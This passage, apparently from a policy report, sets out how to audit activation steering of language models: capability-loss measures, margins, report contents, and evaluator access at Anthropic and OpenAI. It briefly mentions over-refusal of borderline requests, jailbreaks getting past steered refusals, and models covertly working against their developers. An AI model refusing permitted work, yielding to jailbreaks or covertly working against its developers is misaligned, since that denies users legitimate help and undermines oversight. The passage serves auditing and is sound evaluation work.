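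Perplexity takes the least effort to measure but is the hardest to interpret. Raj used 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model, and the rank correlation between relative strength and the rise in perplexity varied widely between models, with 0.56 for Llama 2 and 0.91 for Llama 3.1. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a regulator couldn't set one absolute limit for all of them. Perplexity works better as an alarm. If it jumps after a software change, the developer should repeat the more demanding tests.

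The scale for judged coherence is too coarse for strong models. On the 0-to-2 scale that Yang and colleagues used, a leading model would score 2 almost every time, and mild damage would not show up. A better test is to show the judge a steered and an unsteered answer in random order and ask which is better. The judge should also be capable enough to spot an expert-level error, and people should check a sample of its ratings.

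When steering is meant to make a model more cautious, the auditor needs to count how many harmless requests the model refuses. Leading models seldom refuse plainly innocent requests, so the test should use borderline ones, such as a nurse asking about a fatal dose. The auditor should also test harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, because Goyal and Daumé found that steering could leave ordinary refusals intact while weakening resistance to jailbreaks.

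If an auditor could run only three of these measures, the best choice would probably be multi-step problems harder than GSM8K, a set of agent tasks and the paired refusal tests. MMLU is worth adding because it takes so little effort to run, but it shouldn't be the main evidence for the claim.

### Who should set the margin

A developer who sets the margin alone has an interest in making it generous. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of checking the ones a company has chosen. That is right for the choice of tests, but an audit firm has no special authority to set the size of the margin, which determines how many extra errors users must put up with in return for fewer harmful answers.

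The earlier example shows how to derive a margin from such a judgement. Over a million requests, steering prevents 390 harmful answers and adds 9,990 errors for each point of accuracy lost. If a harmful answer is on average 100 times as bad as an error, the benefit outweighs a loss of up to 3.9 points. If it is only 10 times as bad, the limit is 0.39 points. A general margin of 3 points would be too strict in the first case and far too loose in the second.

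It would be sensible for a regulator or standards body to set the largest acceptable performance loss for each type of use, with a stricter limit for medical advice than for casual conversation. The developer could commit to a stricter limit before testing, and the auditor would choose the test questions. Drug regulators similarly base the allowed loss on the established drug's proven benefit, so that a new drug can't give up most of that benefit and still pass.

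Each measure should have its own margin, because a composite score like SteerScope's can hide a serious loss or a real advantage. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods changed from one metric to another, more so on the 2-billion-parameter model than on the 9-billion one. They also found that some methods beat prompting on particular capabilities.

### What the audit report should contain

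The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse offers a usable outline. Developers following it state what the safeguards must achieve, set out a plan, collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, plan further assessment after release, and justify their conclusion that all this is enough. The guidance covers whether attackers can get past a safeguard but not how the safeguard affects ordinary users, so a steering audit would have to add a limit on capability loss to the initial requirements.

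The report should first identify exactly what the auditor tested. For steering, that means:

- the model version and the software that runs it
- the layer or layers, and a copy or digital fingerprint of the vector
- the strength, and for selective steering the threshold and how often it is crossed
- the tokens at which steering starts and stops
- the relative strength η, with its definition

The list has to include the layer because the best layers to steer differ between models. In Raj's results for four models of similar size, they lay 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

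The results should come from questions that were not used to choose the setting, and some should come from a different subject. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases but statistically clear in only 9. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically kept less than half of their effect on the other. A developer who tests only on new questions of the same kind would overstate the benefit to users, whose conversations cover a wider range of subjects.

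The auditor should compare steering with at least two alternatives. The first is a good system prompt, tested on the same questions. The second is a set of dummy vectors, which show whether the benefit comes from the vector's direction or just from disturbing the model. Raj's real vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length shifted it by about 0.001. Dummy vectors made from the same examples with the labels shuffled are a stricter test. On Llama 3.1, 91% of the real vectors beat the top of the range set by random vectors, but only 53% beat the top of the range set by shuffled ones. These percentages are rough because each setting had only 20 dummies, but they suggest that random vectors alone are too weak a test.

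An auditor should also break results down by language and by type of user. On Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues measured how much of each method's overall improvement in English carried over to four other languages. The main prompt kept all of it, A-PSR kept 92%, and the simple difference of averages kept 46%. Tests in English alone would not have shown the gap between the last two.

Breaking results down by language or user group requires many more test questions. If steering changes 10% of results, confirming that any loss is within a 3-point margin in each of 30 languages takes about 26,000 questions, or 870 per language. Even then, a harmless vector would have an 80% chance of passing in each language and would almost never pass in all 30. With a 5-point margin for each language and the same 870 questions, it would pass in all 30 about 90% of the time, and the 3-point margin could still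 apply to the total. For user groups such as novelists or patients, the auditor would need tasks those people actually bring to the model, which a translation of MMLU would not supply.

Repeating the full audit after every change to the model, the vector or the steering strength would be impractical for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. The report could name a short set of tests for small updates, including perplexity and a few hundred hard problems, and state which results would require a full audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the complete one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public version should include the margin, the number of questions and the worst result, so outsiders can tell a strong pass from a weak one.

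### The models studied and the models sold

No published figure for performance loss can replace such an audit, because most studies used small open models, unlike the models people pay for. Even the best results for selective steering come from open models of at most 70 billion parameters.

Leading models differ from the ones Raj tested in more than size. Raj warns that the results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Steering could change which sub-networks the model uses, a side effect that can't occur in the tested models. Leading models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a uniform vector would act on thousands of tokens instead of a few hundred. They already have extensive safety training and filters, which leaves less for steering to improve.

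Some of these differences could make the losses smaller rather than larger. Auto Steer lowered the 70B model's score by fewer points than the 8B model's, and a stronger model may correct its own errors. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is bigger, so someone has to run the test on the product itself.

### Access to the model and to the switch

To run the paired test, an auditor needs two things that customers don't have. The first is a way to turn steering off without changing anything else, because the public service would give only steered answers. The second is access to activations, or at least to their lengths and their projections onto the vector. The auditor needs this data to calculate η, check how often a selective method acts, and confirm that the vector in use is the one in the report.

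Developers have fair reasons to be careful about sharing the unsteered model, which may be more dangerous, and activations, which can reveal how the company built its model. A secure room on the company's premises would address most of these concerns, as would an interface that takes the auditor's questions and returns the steered and unsteered answers with summary figures for the activations. The auditor would still have to compare some of the steered answers with those from the public service, in case the company used weaker steering for the test.

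In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, with the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

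That should be enough to run a paired test, though it is unclear whether METR can see the details of the model's architecture that it would need. The same CNA story lists model architecture as still off limits, but a shorter version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from publications. If the limit applies only to publication, METR could check the layer and the size of the activations and leave them out of its public report; otherwise, it might not be able to check them at all. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

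OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The company says they can use some of the resources its own researchers use, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes model checkpoints, source code and evaluation data. These are the right materials for a steering audit, but each assessor gets only what its assignment requires.

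| Assessor at OpenAI | Assignment | Use for a steering audit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can test selected models and checkpoints independently |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Closest to the access needed, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Can sample checkpoints from that run |
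| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Could judge whether those tests would reveal side effects |

None of these assignments involves measuring how a safety control affects ordinary performance. The assignments come from OpenAI's text, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That post welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, agrees that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

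For steering, that last restriction could keep the unsteered model's score from the public. If OpenAI released only the steered version of a model, it could argue that the unsteered version is an internal model, and the public would see the score with steering but not how much steering had lowered it.

An auditor also needs to know which settings the developer tried and dropped, so contact with staff matters. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)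 contrasts the program's terms with METR's own view that independent experiments ideally need the codebase and infrastructure an employee would have.

An auditor of steering should insist on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's six-person team, which will spend four months at OpenAI, has secured this right, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls meta-transparency. Transluce will likewise publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An auditor with this right could at least tell readers if a company declined to switch steering off for the test.
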